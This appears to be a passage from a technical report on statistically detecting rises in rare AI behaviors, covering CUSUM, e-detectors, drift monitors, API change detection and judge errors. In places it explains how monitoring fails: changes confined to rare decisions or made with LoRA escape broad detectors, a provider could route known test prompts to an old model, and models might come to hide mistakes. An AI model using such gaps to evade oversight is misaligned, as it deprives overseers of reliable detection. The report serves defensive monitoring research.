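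With *h* = 6.9, detecting a doubling takes 6.9 / 0.386, or about 18 expected baseline cases. At a baseline of one per million, that is 18 million interactions. For a 10% rise, the denominator is 0.0048 and the delay is about 1.4 billion interactions. An operator who judges a million interactions a day would wait 18 days to detect the doubling and almost four years to detect the 10% rise.

CUSUM needs more interactions on average than the 12 million required by a single test with a known baseline, but it doesn't require knowing when the doubling happened, and it can run for years with few false alarms.

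### What the approximate delay leaves out

The formula treats *S* as rising steadily from zero to the threshold, but *S* also falls by chance. The reset at zero cancels some of those falls, which shortens the delay. The last case usually carries *S* past the threshold, which lengthens the delay. When the rate doubles, the first effect is larger, and the exact average delay is about 16 million interactions instead of the formula's 18 million. Individual delays have a standard deviation of about 10 million, so a wait of 30 million would not be unusual.

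The formula also assumes the analyst chose the right *r*. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), which develops a method for monitoring hospitals, warns that a CUSUM designed for one size of change may detect changes of other sizes late. The last column below gives exact averages for a CUSUM designed for a doubling, with a threshold of 6.9, continuous updating and a baseline of one per million.

| True rate ratio | Approximate delay if designed for this ratio | Average interactions before an alert if designed for a doubling |
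|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | not applicable | 4.0 billion |
| 1.1 | 1.4 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 1.2 | 367 million | 400 million |
| 1.5 | 64 million | 56 million |
| 2 | 18 million | 16 million |
| 3 | 5.3 million | 6.3 million |

CUSUMs with the same threshold can have very different average run lengths. With *h* = 6.9, a CUSUM designed for a 10% rise would run for about 217 billion interactions between false alarms, compared with 4 billion for one designed for a doubling. This difference makes the CUSUM designed for a doubling look better at detecting a 10% rise. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 4 billion interactions, the CUSUM designed for a 10% rise needs a threshold of only about 3.1, and its delay in detecting that rise falls to roughly 450 million interactions. That is still almost thirty times the delay for a doubling.

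An analyst who does not know what size of shift to expect can run several CUSUMs at once, each designed for a different ratio. Ward and colleagues developed an algorithm that covers every ratio above 1. It keeps only the past dates that could still prove to be the best-fitting start of a rise. After a billion time steps, it keeps about 11 dates on average, so it can run on a satellite's small computer.

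Finally, the formula treats the baseline rate as known. If the true rate was always 20% above the assumed baseline, the table's third row applies even though nothing has changed, and false alarms come every 400 million interactions instead of every 4 billion. Errors of this size are common, because a baseline estimated from 25 million interactions rests on about 25 cases and has a standard deviation of 20%. Reducing that to 5% takes 400 million interactions.

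### Why testing every day inflates false alarms

Many operators would find it more natural to repeat an ordinary significance test every day. If each test uses only that day's data and has a 5% false alarm probability, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Over a year, a false alarm is almost certain.

When each test uses all the data collected so far, successive tests give similar results, so false alarms build up more slowly. For roughly normal data and evenly spaced tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. The chance keeps rising toward 100% as tests are added, because a random sum will eventually stray more than 1.96 standard deviations from its expected value.

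Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the problem in a monitor for language-model products. The monitor repeatedly gave a judge model a fixed set of human-labeled examples and tested whether the gap between its scores and the human labels had changed. According to Li, the standard industry practice is to test a rolling window of recent scores after every new score, with a 5% false alarm probability for each test. On data where nothing had changed, this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with one dataset and 67% with another. When Li introduced a change, 16 of 60 runs with the first dataset raised an alert before the change occurred.

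These runs concerned average scores and were short, with at most 240 scores each, so their percentages don't carry over to rare behaviors. The cause of the false alarms still applies, though, and checking a log of rare behaviors every day for a year creates even more chances for one than Li's runs did.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the analyst fixes the sample size beforehand. A confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct sequences that keep this guarantee however long monitoring continues and whose widths still shrink to zero. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the analyst can recalculate the interval continuously and decide when to stop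 based on the data so far, without raising the error probability above the chosen limit.

Intervals have to be wider to allow for repeated testing. With one common construction, based on the normal distribution, the interval is about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary one at the sample size where it performs best. Width is inversely proportional to the square root of the expected count, so matching the precision of an ordinary interval takes about 2.4 times as many interactions. This multiple is larger at other sample sizes.

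The same idea gives a quick test when the analyst knows when a shift would have happened, for example at the release of a new model. The analyst starts with a value of 1 at the release and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new batch. If the rate has not changed, this running product has an average of 1 at any stopping time, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Raising an alert only at 20 therefore keeps the false alarm probability within 5% over the monitor's whole life, however often anyone checks the product. Because ln 20 is 3.0, detecting a doubling of the rate takes about 8 million interactions on average, if the baseline is known.

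Software companies already use such methods to stop bad releases. In a canary test, a company gives a new version to a small random group of users and compares it with the old one before releasing it to everyone. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that Netflix uses sequential tests for this purpose. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a sequential test for counts of errors and other events. It models each version's events as a Poisson process whose rate may vary over time and tests whether the processes are the same, so changes in traffic that affect both versions equally do not cause false alarms.

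### E-detectors

When the date of the shift is unknown, the analyst can start a new running product at every batch. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops this approach. Each running measure of evidence is an e-process, meaning that its average is at most 1 at any stopping time if there has been no shift. An e-detector combines the e-processes that started at different times, either by adding them up or by taking the largest, as CUSUM does.

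This controls false alarms because each e-process averages at most 1 when there is no shift. After *n* batches, there are *n* e-processes, so their sum averages at most *n*, even if the stopping time depends on the data. If the analyst raises an alert when the sum reaches 1,000, the average number of batches before a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000. The largest e-process can't exceed the sum, so the guarantee also covers the CUSUM version, which gives the e^*h* bound above. With the same threshold, the sum detects a shift at least as early as the largest e-process, and Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the analyst can't calculate a tighter threshold.

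E-detectors do not require independent observations or an exact model of the data before the shift. The paper illustrates this with the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much from season to season for a simple model. The method detects the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned, with a threshold that guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm.

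An e-detector for a behavior log could allow the rate to vary as long as each interaction's chance of showing the behavior, given everything before it, stayed below a limit. Clustered cases can still break this condition, because a user who keeps repeating a successful request makes the next case much more likely.

Controlling the average run length still permits occasional false alarms. An operator may want at most a 5% chance of any false alarm over the monitor's life. Shin and colleagues show that an e-detector can provide this by giving the e-processes starting weights that sum to at most 1. Later e-processes start with less weight, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift. If each batch has a million interactions and the *k*th e-process has a weight of 1 / (*k*(*k* + 1)), a doubling of the behavior's rate in the first batch takes about 10 million interactions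 to detect, while one that begins after 1,000 batches takes about 44 million.

Allowing for several sizes of shift also delays detection. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes averaging e-detectors designed for different shifts, which preserves the guarantee. With ten rate ratios of equal weight, the e-detector for the ratio closest to the true one has to reach a value ten times as high. This adds ln 10, or 2.3, to its threshold on the log scale, and about 6 million interactions to the delay in detecting a doubling of the rate.

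In Li's comparison, an e-process raised false alarms in 3% of runs on both datasets. It detected each of three kinds of change in 97% of runs on the first dataset and 83% to 100% of runs on the second. A detector related to CUSUM, with a threshold set from 60 runs of unchanged data, also kept false alarms below 10%, but it detected the subtlest change in only 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second. The e-process was therefore more sensitive here, as well as safe to check continuously. This advantage may not hold in general, since CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay when its assumptions hold.

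### Watching many behaviors at once

Operators rarely monitor just one behavior. With 1,000 behaviors and a 5% false alarm probability for each, about 50 tests would raise false alarms each round. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

With 1,000 tests, each can have a false alarm probability of only 0.005%. This raises *z*_α in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 4.06, so the first factor becomes (4.06 + 0.84)², or about 24, instead of 7.85, and each test needs about three times as many interactions. Detecting a doubling from one per million then requires 72 million interactions per period instead of 23.5 million. The total doesn't grow a thousandfold, because the same judged log can be used for all 1,000 tests if the judge labels every behavior in each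 interaction.

Monitoring 1,000 behaviors with CUSUM at the same overall frequency of false alarms requires each monitor's average run length to be 1,000 times as long. This raises the threshold from 6.9 to 13.8, and the approximate delay in detecting a doubled rate grows from 18 million to 36 million interactions.

Splitting the traffic by topic also increases the number of tests, but it can catch shifts that pooled monitoring misses. Li monitored scores separately for each combination of quality measure and topic. When quality fell in just one topic, the separate monitors detected the fall at three sampling budgets, while a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it at any of them.

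The same is true of rare behaviors. Suppose traffic divides equally among 30 topics, the overall rate is one per million, and the rate doubles in one topic. The overall rate rises by only 3.3%, and a single pooled test needs about 14 billion interactions per period to detect it. Thirty separate tests with a Bonferroni correction need about 1.4 billion in total. But if the rate doubled in every topic, the pooled test would need only 23.5 million. An operator can run both kinds of test with a slightly stricter correction.

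### Slow drift

A gradual shift can become large without a noticeable jump. If a behavior starts at one per million interactions and its rate grows by 2% a week, the rate after a year will be about 2.8 times as high (1.02^52).

If the analyst compares each week with the one before, the rate ratio is always 1.02, and the formula for comparing two periods gives a requirement of about 40 billion interactions a week. Comparing the current rate with a baseline from a year earlier requires only about 9 million interactions in each period. The table gives the requirement for other gaps, assuming 80% power, a 5% false alarm probability and a constant rate within each period.

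| Age of the baseline | Rate ratio | Interactions needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.02 | 40 billion |
| 4 weeks | 1.08 | 2.4 billion |
| 13 weeks | 1.29 | 209 million |
| 26 weeks | 1.67 | 46 million |
| 52 weeks | 2.80 | 9 million |

Many monitors use a rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous four weeks. In this example, the current week's rate is always about 5% above that average, even after five years, when the behavior has become more than 170 times as common. The baseline rises along with the rate, so the comparison does not show the total increase. Detecting the constant 5% gap would take about 4 billion interactions a week.

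Rolling baselines make more sense when slow changes are harmless. Ward and colleagues want their satellites to ignore the background radiation, which varies over minutes to days, and to detect bursts that last from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. In one test on real data, they estimated the background from past observations but left out the latest four seconds, so that a burst could not raise its own baseline. They also show that a moving average can cause false alarms when the background rises, because the average lags behind and a sensitive detector registers the small, persistent gap as a long, faint burst. With an AI system, a slow rise may be what the operator needs to find, so the baseline has to be old, and leaving out only the most recent data is not enough.

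### When the product changes

A frozen baseline is a reference rate or period that the operator does not update. Comparing new data with it keeps slow drift visible, but the comparison also reflects every other change since then. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the tools and documents available to the system, user feedback, and refusal rules may drift, as well as the model and the users' prompts. After a year of updates, a significant difference from the baseline may only confirm that the product has changed.

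The operator could set a new baseline after every major release, but this can hide the drift again. In the example of 2% weekly growth, suppose the operator resets the baseline every 13 weeks and judges 10 million interactions for each comparison. The chance of detecting any given quarter's rise is at most about 15%, while comparing the start of the year with its end has about an 80% chance of detecting the total rise. It is safer to compare new data with the old baselines as well as the latest one. The extra comparisons require a Bonferroni or similar correction, but for a handful of tests, Bonferroni increases the required sample by much less than the threefold increase for 1,000 tests.

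Some changes in the normal rate are predictable, such as those that follow the working week. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) adapts CUSUM to call-center data, where call volume follows a regular pattern. The analyst replaces the constant expected count *b* with a separate forecast for each batch. This works for a behavior log if the pattern is stable and the forecast excludes the slow growth the monitor is meant to detect. A model that refits its trend every week would treat drift as normal, just as a rolling average does.

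When releasing a new version, an operator can avoid comparing it with old logs by running a canary test, which keeps the old version running for a random share of users. Both versions then receive the same kinds of requests at the same time, so a difference between them points to the new version. Detecting a doubling from one per million still takes about 23.5 million interactions with each version, so the test has to last long enough or include enough users. Running the old version for a year would also reveal slow changes in the model, but the operator would have to maintain an outdated product and keep some users on it.

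An operator who cannot find a suitable baseline can start from the rate that would be unacceptable. Most work on change-point detection fixes the frequency of false alarms at a given baseline rate and then minimizes the detection delay. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, instead considers fixing the acceptable delay at a given rate after the change and making false alarms as rare as possible. For example, an operator might require an alert within 10 million interactions, on average, after a behavior reaches three per million. That requirement stays the same when the product changes, although the frequency of false alarms still depends on the normal rate.

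## How standard drift monitors perform on rare behaviors

Most monitoring software for machine learning looks for broad changes in a model's inputs, outputs or error rate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, covers detection techniques including fixed thresholds, significance tests, trained classifiers, language-model judges and separate checks on subgroups of the data. These methods work well when a change affects a large share of interactions. In their standard form, however, most of them miss a behavior that rises from one to ten per million, even when the log contains plenty of evidence of it.

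### Changed inputs and changed responses

A change in either the users or the model can shift the rate of a behavior. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a situation in which the behavior could occur, and the model shows it in 1% of those conversations. The rate is then one per million conversations, and doubling either share doubles the rate.

In machine learning, covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone, and concept drift is a change in the relation between an input and its label. In most research on these changes, the model is fixed and the world changes, as when a new kind of fraud makes an old fraud detector wrong. In a log of AI behavior, the label records whether the response shows the behavior, so a change in the model itself also counts as concept drift. Both kinds of change can happen at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model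 and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of a disease that becomes more common during an epidemic while mutations alter its symptoms.

*WATCH* (2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs. When it raises an alert, it tries to diagnose whether the cause is concept drift or inputs too unfamiliar to adapt to. Many simpler monitors compare only inputs, so they cannot detect when a model starts responding differently to the same requests.

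### Monitors that follow an error rate

The Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* in 2004, follows a classifier's error rate. After *i* examples with an observed error rate of *p*, the standard deviation of that rate is

*s* = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *i*)

The method stores the values of *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when the current sum exceeds the stored *p* by two of the stored standard deviations, and declares drift at three. In most of the artificial tests, Gama and colleagues changed the rule that determined the correct answer after every 1,000 examples, in several cases by reversing it, which turns nearly every correct prediction into an error.

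An analyst could apply the same rule to a behavior rate, but the first case would count as drift, because *p* and *s* are both zero until then and so the threshold is zero too. Suppose the rate is one per million and the analyst avoids this problem by setting the stored values only after 100 million interactions. If the rate then doubles, the method declares drift after about 25 million more interactions. If the rate instead doubles after a billion interactions, the delay is about 68 million, because the method averages over everything since the start. CUSUM, the cumulative-sum procedure described earlier, does not slow down this way.

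The larger problem is that the method usually tracks all errors together. *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (2015) points out that it can miss a drastic fall in recall for a rare class if the total number of errors stays the same. Even if the total changes, common errors can hide a change in rare ones. If 1% of interactions contain some error, and one serious kind rises from one to ten per million, the total rises from 1% to 1.0009%. Detecting that rise in the total takes about 1.9 billion interactions per period, compared with 1.1 million for a test that counts only the serious kind.

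Researchers have adapted drift detectors to unbalanced data, but not to classes as rare as one in a million. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) reports experiments in which the rarer class made up a tenth of the examples. Recall for that class still fell to zero for some learners, which can prevent a detector that monitors recall from finding any drift.

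ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, replaces the long average with a window of recent data. It tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part when the two averages differ by more than a threshold. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà, who published the method in 2007, derived the threshold from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. To estimate a rate to within ε with 95% confidence, the inequality requires

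*n* = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2ε²)

For an ε of one per million, *n* is about 1.8 trillion. A Poisson test detects an increase of that size, from one to two per million, with about 23.5 million interactions per period.

Hoeffding's inequality needs so much data because it covers any quantity between 0 and 1, including one with the largest possible variance, 1/4. The variance of a one-per-million behavior is about one millionth, or 250,000 times smaller. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance, and Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved versions that estimate it from the data. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives the margin of error on one side as

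√(2*v* × ln(2/δ) / *n*) + 7 × ln(2/δ) / (3(*n* − 1))

where *v* is the sample variance and δ is the error probability. With *v* at one millionth and a δ of 2.5% on each side, the margin shrinks to one per million after about 25 million interactions. An ordinary interval based on the normal distribution gets there after about 4 million, but its 95% confidence is only approximate. The empirical Bernstein bound therefore removes nearly all of the gap. Bifet and Gavaldà also gave ADWIN a threshold that uses the variance, and an analyst who monitors rare behaviors should choose that version.

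### Monitors that compare distributions

The population stability index, or PSI, comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether this year's applicants resemble those on whom they built a model. The analyst divides the data into categories and calculates

PSI = Σ (*P* − *Q*) × ln(*P* / *Q*)

where *Q* is a category's share in the baseline, *P* is its share in the later period, and the sum covers all categories. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures, gives the customary reading: below 0.1 there is hardly any change, and above 0.2 the change is significant. Others put the upper level at 0.25.

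Suppose a monitor sorts interactions into two categories, those with the behavior and those without it, and the behavior's rate rises from one to ten per million. The first category adds 0.000009 × ln 10, or about 0.00002, to the index, and the second adds a negligible amount. The index is therefore about 5,000 times smaller than 0.1. It would reach 0.1 only if the behavior rose from one per million to about 1.1% of all interactions.

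More data would not trigger the alert, because the true value of the index is far below the alert level. With 100 million interactions per period, however, chance alone produces an index of about 0.00000002, a thousandth of the value that the tenfold rise produces. A monitor with an alert level calculated from the sample size would therefore detect the rise easily. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites work showing that the right alert levels depend on the sample size and the number of categories.

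According to the same review, the index becomes infinite when a category appears in only one of the two samples. If the baseline has no cases and the later period has one, the monitor therefore raises an alert, although a single case is almost no evidence of a shift. Analysts can avoid this by merging rare categories into a larger one, but then the comparison no longer measures the rare behavior separately.

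The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a numerical score, such as response length or a judge's rating. For every value of the score, it computes the share of each sample at or below that value, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If nine more interactions per million show the behavior and the rest are unchanged, the true gap is at most 0.000009. With *n* interactions in each period, a test with a 5% false alarm probability raises an alarm only if the observed gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/*n*). This threshold falls to 0.000009 only when *n* reaches 46 billion.

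Kernel two-sample tests can compare whole texts or images. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two items are, and the test checks whether items from different samples are less similar, on average, than items from the same sample. The usual measure of this difference is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, a change in nine interactions per million can move the squared MMD by at most 2 × 0.000009², or about 1.6 in 10 billion. The standard calculation also compares every pair of items. Doubling the sample roughly quadruples the computation, so analysts tend to use small samples.

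The table gives approximate requirements for detecting a rise from one to ten per million, assuming perfect labels. The first and third rows are for 80% power. The other numbers make the monitors look better than they would at 80% power, because they only require the average change to reach the alert threshold. The ADWIN figures also leave out the correction for trying many splits.

| Monitor | Interactions needed in each period |
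|---|---|
| Exact test on the number of cases | 1.1 million |
| ADWIN with a variance-aware threshold | 2 million |
| Test on an overall error rate of 1% | 1.9 billion |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 46 billion |
| ADWIN with the Hoeffding threshold | 54 billion |
| PSI with an alert level of 0.1 | no number is enough |

### Controlled tests of shift detectors

Experiments with these monitors have used changes that are far more common. The best-known comparison is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). It used two standard sets of small images, altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images by adding noise, rotating them or making other changes, and gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 test images. The best detector applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the outputs of an image classifier. It detected 19% of all the simulated shifts with 10 images and 79% with 10,000. When only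 10% of the images were altered, it detected 28% of shifts with 200 images, 54% with 1,000 and 66% with 10,000.

Rabanser and colleagues considered a shift affecting 10% of the data a hard case and suggested that methods for finding individual outliers might suit it better. That share is 10,000 times as large as ten per million. They ran the kernel tests on at most 1,000 images because larger samples required too much computation. A sample of 1,000 interactions has only a 1% chance of containing a single case of a ten-per-million behavior, so no statistical test could reliably detect the behavior from it.

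In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms instead. He simulated 30 days of monitoring with census records, in daily batches of 50 to 500. Although nothing had changed, PSI with an alert level of 0.2 raised an alert on all 30 days at a batch size of 50, on 29 days at 100 and on fewer than two at 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the test detected the shift on as many as 90% of days. MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing. PSI can therefore raise constant false alarms in small batches yet miss a tenfold rise in a rare behavior in a very large log.

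Conformal test martingales are a newer family of sequential monitors that rank each new observation's score among earlier scores and accumulate evidence of a shift when the ranks stop looking random. In the original version, data from after a shift gradually join the earlier scores and start to look normal, just as slow drift does with a rolling baseline. Later work therefore compares new scores with a fixed reference set. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) reports that one such method still reacted about nine times more slowly when the shift came after 4,000 stable observations. The paper attributes this to a betting rule that aims to do nearly as well as the best constant bet over the whole history, which is a poor target when the shift comes late.

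Detecting rare behaviors also requires a large reference set. With 1,000 reference conversations, a new conversation can rank no higher than the most extreme of 1,001. On average, about 1,000 conversations per million get that rank by chance, so nine more from a rare behavior make little difference. For a one-in-a-million event to stand out, the reference set would need to contain millions of conversations.

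### Alerts for harm above a tolerance

Rabanser and colleagues also found a statistically significant shift between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits. The sixes lean slightly differently in the two sets, which did not harm the classifier. With enough data, a sensitive monitor will detect many such differences.

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose raising an alert only when a defined harm has become more frequent by more than a stated tolerance. The harm can be any bounded loss, such as a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. The analyst first calculates an upper confidence bound, *U*, on the average loss in the baseline. As labeled data arrive, the analyst updates a lower bound, *L*, on the average loss since monitoring began. The alert comes when

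*L* > *U* + tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on a model's error rate in deployment exceeds an upper bound on its original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the analyst can check it after every observation. A 5% false alarm probability, for example, can be split equally between the two bounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor on a digit classifier, using distorted images in batches of 50 and a tolerance of ten percentage points. Blurred images raised no alarm, but shifted ones did, although people can read shifted digits easily.

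This approach suits rare behaviors better than a general shift test because it counts the behavior itself. The published tests use tolerances of five to ten percentage points, or 50,000 to 100,000 cases per million, so an operator would need a much smaller one. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a relative tolerance. Suppose the baseline has 100 cases in 100 million interactions and the operator wants an alert only if the rate has more than doubled. The upper bound on the baseline is 1.22 per million, so the lower bound on the new rate has to exceed 2.43 per million. If the true rate is three per million from the start of monitoring, an alert takes about 36 million interactions with an ordinary interval and roughly 86 million with a confidence sequence. CUSUM can detect a tripling in about 5 million interactions, but its alert shows only that the rate has risen, not that it has more than doubled.

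A rise that comes late takes even longer to detect, because *L* applies to the average rate over the whole monitoring period. If the rate is one per million for the first 100 million interactions and three per million afterward, the average passes two per million only after another 100 million interactions. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step to remedy this, as e-detectors do.

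The method also needs true labels, though they may arrive late or cover only some interactions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by combining a few of them with many automated ones.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test whether a language model's outputs have shifted by more than a set tolerance. Their sequential test detected changes in toxicity and translation performance with hundreds of prompts, because every response has a toxicity or quality score and so contributes some evidence. But if a behavior occurs ten times per million responses, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the responses to 500 prompts will show it.

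### Detecting a changed model from outside

Customers and researchers who use a model through an API usually cannot see the provider's logs, but they can send the same prompts at different times and test whether the responses come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem and compares candidate tests on a million responses from five models, including versions with compressed weights. *You've Changed* (2025) uses Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on features such as word count and the share of long words.

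More recent methods detect much smaller changes at far lower cost. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its reply. They tested this method on 290 altered versions of five open models. The changes included fine-tuning (further training on new examples), adding random noise to the weights and removing some weights. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, was 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An implementation of model equality testing had an AUC of 0.67 and cost about a thousand times as much.

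Many providers do not return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, so the reply varies even at temperature zero, which should always select the most likely token. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie. With five such prompts and three replies to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine models, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

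Hourly log-probability tests of 189 commercial services over more than four months produced 37 suspected changes. None of the providers who replied to the researchers confirmed any of these, though one said it makes changes regularly. The near-tie method, used on 53 commercial services for 23 days, found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matches a model replacement listed in the provider's public changelog.

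### When only rare decisions change

Broad monitors, such as those that track first-token probabilities, don't require anyone to list the behaviors to count in advance, and such a list can leave out the one that matters. Updates also tend to have side effects. Chauvin and colleagues argue in the log-probability paper that most modifications affect all of a model's weights, and that fine-tuning in one domain is known to change responses in others. An update that made a model more likely to hide mistakes might therefore also change its reply to the prompt "x". In that case, 15 short requests could reveal the change in a day, while counting hidden mistakes would take months.

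An alert from a broad drift monitor is weak evidence that a rare behavior has become more common. Suppose that one update in 100 makes the behavior more common, and that the monitor detects every update. After an alert, the probability that the behavior has become more common is still 1%. The operator already knows when it released an update, so the alert adds little unless the change was accidental. In 2025, for example, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded responses for weeks before anyone noticed, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

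The absence of an alert is also weak evidence that a model hasn't changed. The altered models in these tests had changes spread through their weights, and the fine-tuning used ordinary conversations. None of the changes was meant to affect only rare decisions, so the detection rates may not apply to a change that does. All the methods in the log-probability study had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. A provider could also recognize the test prompts and send them to the old model.

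Tests that compare responses are also limited by their prompts. If an update changes the response to only ten conversations per million, a set of 25 prompts drawn at random from traffic has a 0.025% chance of including one of them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on resellers of AI models, warns that the test covers only the evaluated samples and cannot certify that a reseller provides the right model. Fixed prompts also cannot reveal a rise in a behavior caused by a change in what users do.

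Broad monitors are more useful for dating a change. Once an analyst knows when a model changed, a sequential test that starts at that date can detect a doubling in a rare behavior's rate with about half as many judged interactions as a CUSUM that has to allow for a change on any date. But an analyst who starts such a test after every alert needs a stricter threshold and loses some of the time saved.

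## What an imperfect judge does to rare-event counts

The sample sizes so far hold only if the judge labels every interaction correctly. Real judges miss some cases and flag some harmless interactions. When a behavior is very rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose a behavior occurs once per million interactions, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of one per 10,000. In a million interactions, the judge correctly flags 0.9 cases on average and wrongly flags about 100, so fewer than 1% of its flags are real.

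If the behavior rate is *p*, the recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the share of interactions that the judge flags is

*q* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula to study errors in Pinterest's daily estimates of how often users see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of views show such content and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flags are false. The judge in the example above has a false-positive rate ten times lower, but the behavior is a thousand times rarer, so the judge flags it at about 101 times the true rate.

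A detector can score well on common measures of accuracy and still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that separates attacks from harmless transcripts well, with an AUC of 0.88. When 2% of transcripts contained an attack, a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks produced 12 false alerts for every real one. If 0.1% of transcripts contained an attack, only 0.4% of alerts would be real. By the same arithmetic, at one attack per million transcripts, about four alerts in a million would be real.

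### Detecting a doubling from raw flags

An analyst who does not check the flags can still compare their number in two periods. If the behavior rate doubles, the judge flags 101.8 interactions per million instead of 100.9. With *n* million interactions in each period, the average difference is 0.9*n* and its variance is (100.9 + 101.8) × *n*. Solving for *n* as in the earlier comparison of two periods, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm probability, gives

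*n* = 7.85 × 202.7 / 0.81 ≈ 1,960

The analyst needs about 1.96 billion interactions per period, compared with 23.5 million if the labels are perfect. At a million judged interactions a day, each period would last more than five years instead of 24 days.

Nearly all of the increase comes from false positives. The table keeps the recall at 90% and the behavior rate at one per million.

| False-positive rate | Flags per million | Share of flags that are real | Interactions per period to detect a doubling |
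|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 100% | 26 million |
| 1 per million | 1.9 | 47% | 46 million |
| 1 per 100,000 | 10.9 | 8% | 220 million |
| 1 per 10,000 | 100.9 | 0.9% | 1.96 billion |
| 1 per 1,000 | 1,000.9 | 0.09% | 19 billion |
| 1 per 100 | 10,001 | 0.009% | 194 billion |

When false positives dominate, the number of interactions needed to detect a given relative shift is proportional to the false-positive rate and inversely proportional to the square of the behavior rate. A behavior ten times rarer therefore requires about a hundred times as many interactions, compared with ten times as many if the labels were perfect.

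If nobody will check the flags, it is worth giving up recall to avoid false positives. A judge with only 50% recall and a false-positive rate of one per 100,000 needs about 675 million interactions per period, a third of the number in the example. Dobi and colleagues make a similar choice at Pinterest, writing the judge's prompts to minimize false positives as long as recall stays acceptable.

### A floor that more data cannot remove

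The figure of 1.96 billion assumes that the false-positive rate is exactly the same in both periods. Suppose the behavior rate doesn't change, but the false-positive rate rises by 1%, from 100 to 101 per million. This adds one flag per million, slightly more than the 0.9 that a doubling of the behavior would add, so an analyst can't tell from the number of flags which of the two happened.

Collecting more data makes this mistake more likely. With 1.96 billion interactions per period, the 1% rise in false positives would trigger an alert 88% of the time, and with 10 billion it would do so almost every time. Dobi and colleagues report a similar problem with more common content. In many of Pinterest's policy areas, day-to-day variation comes more from labeling decisions and changes in the mix of topics than from sampling. Where labeling is the limiting factor, they advise improving the prompt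 and adding human checks, because a larger sample alone does not help.

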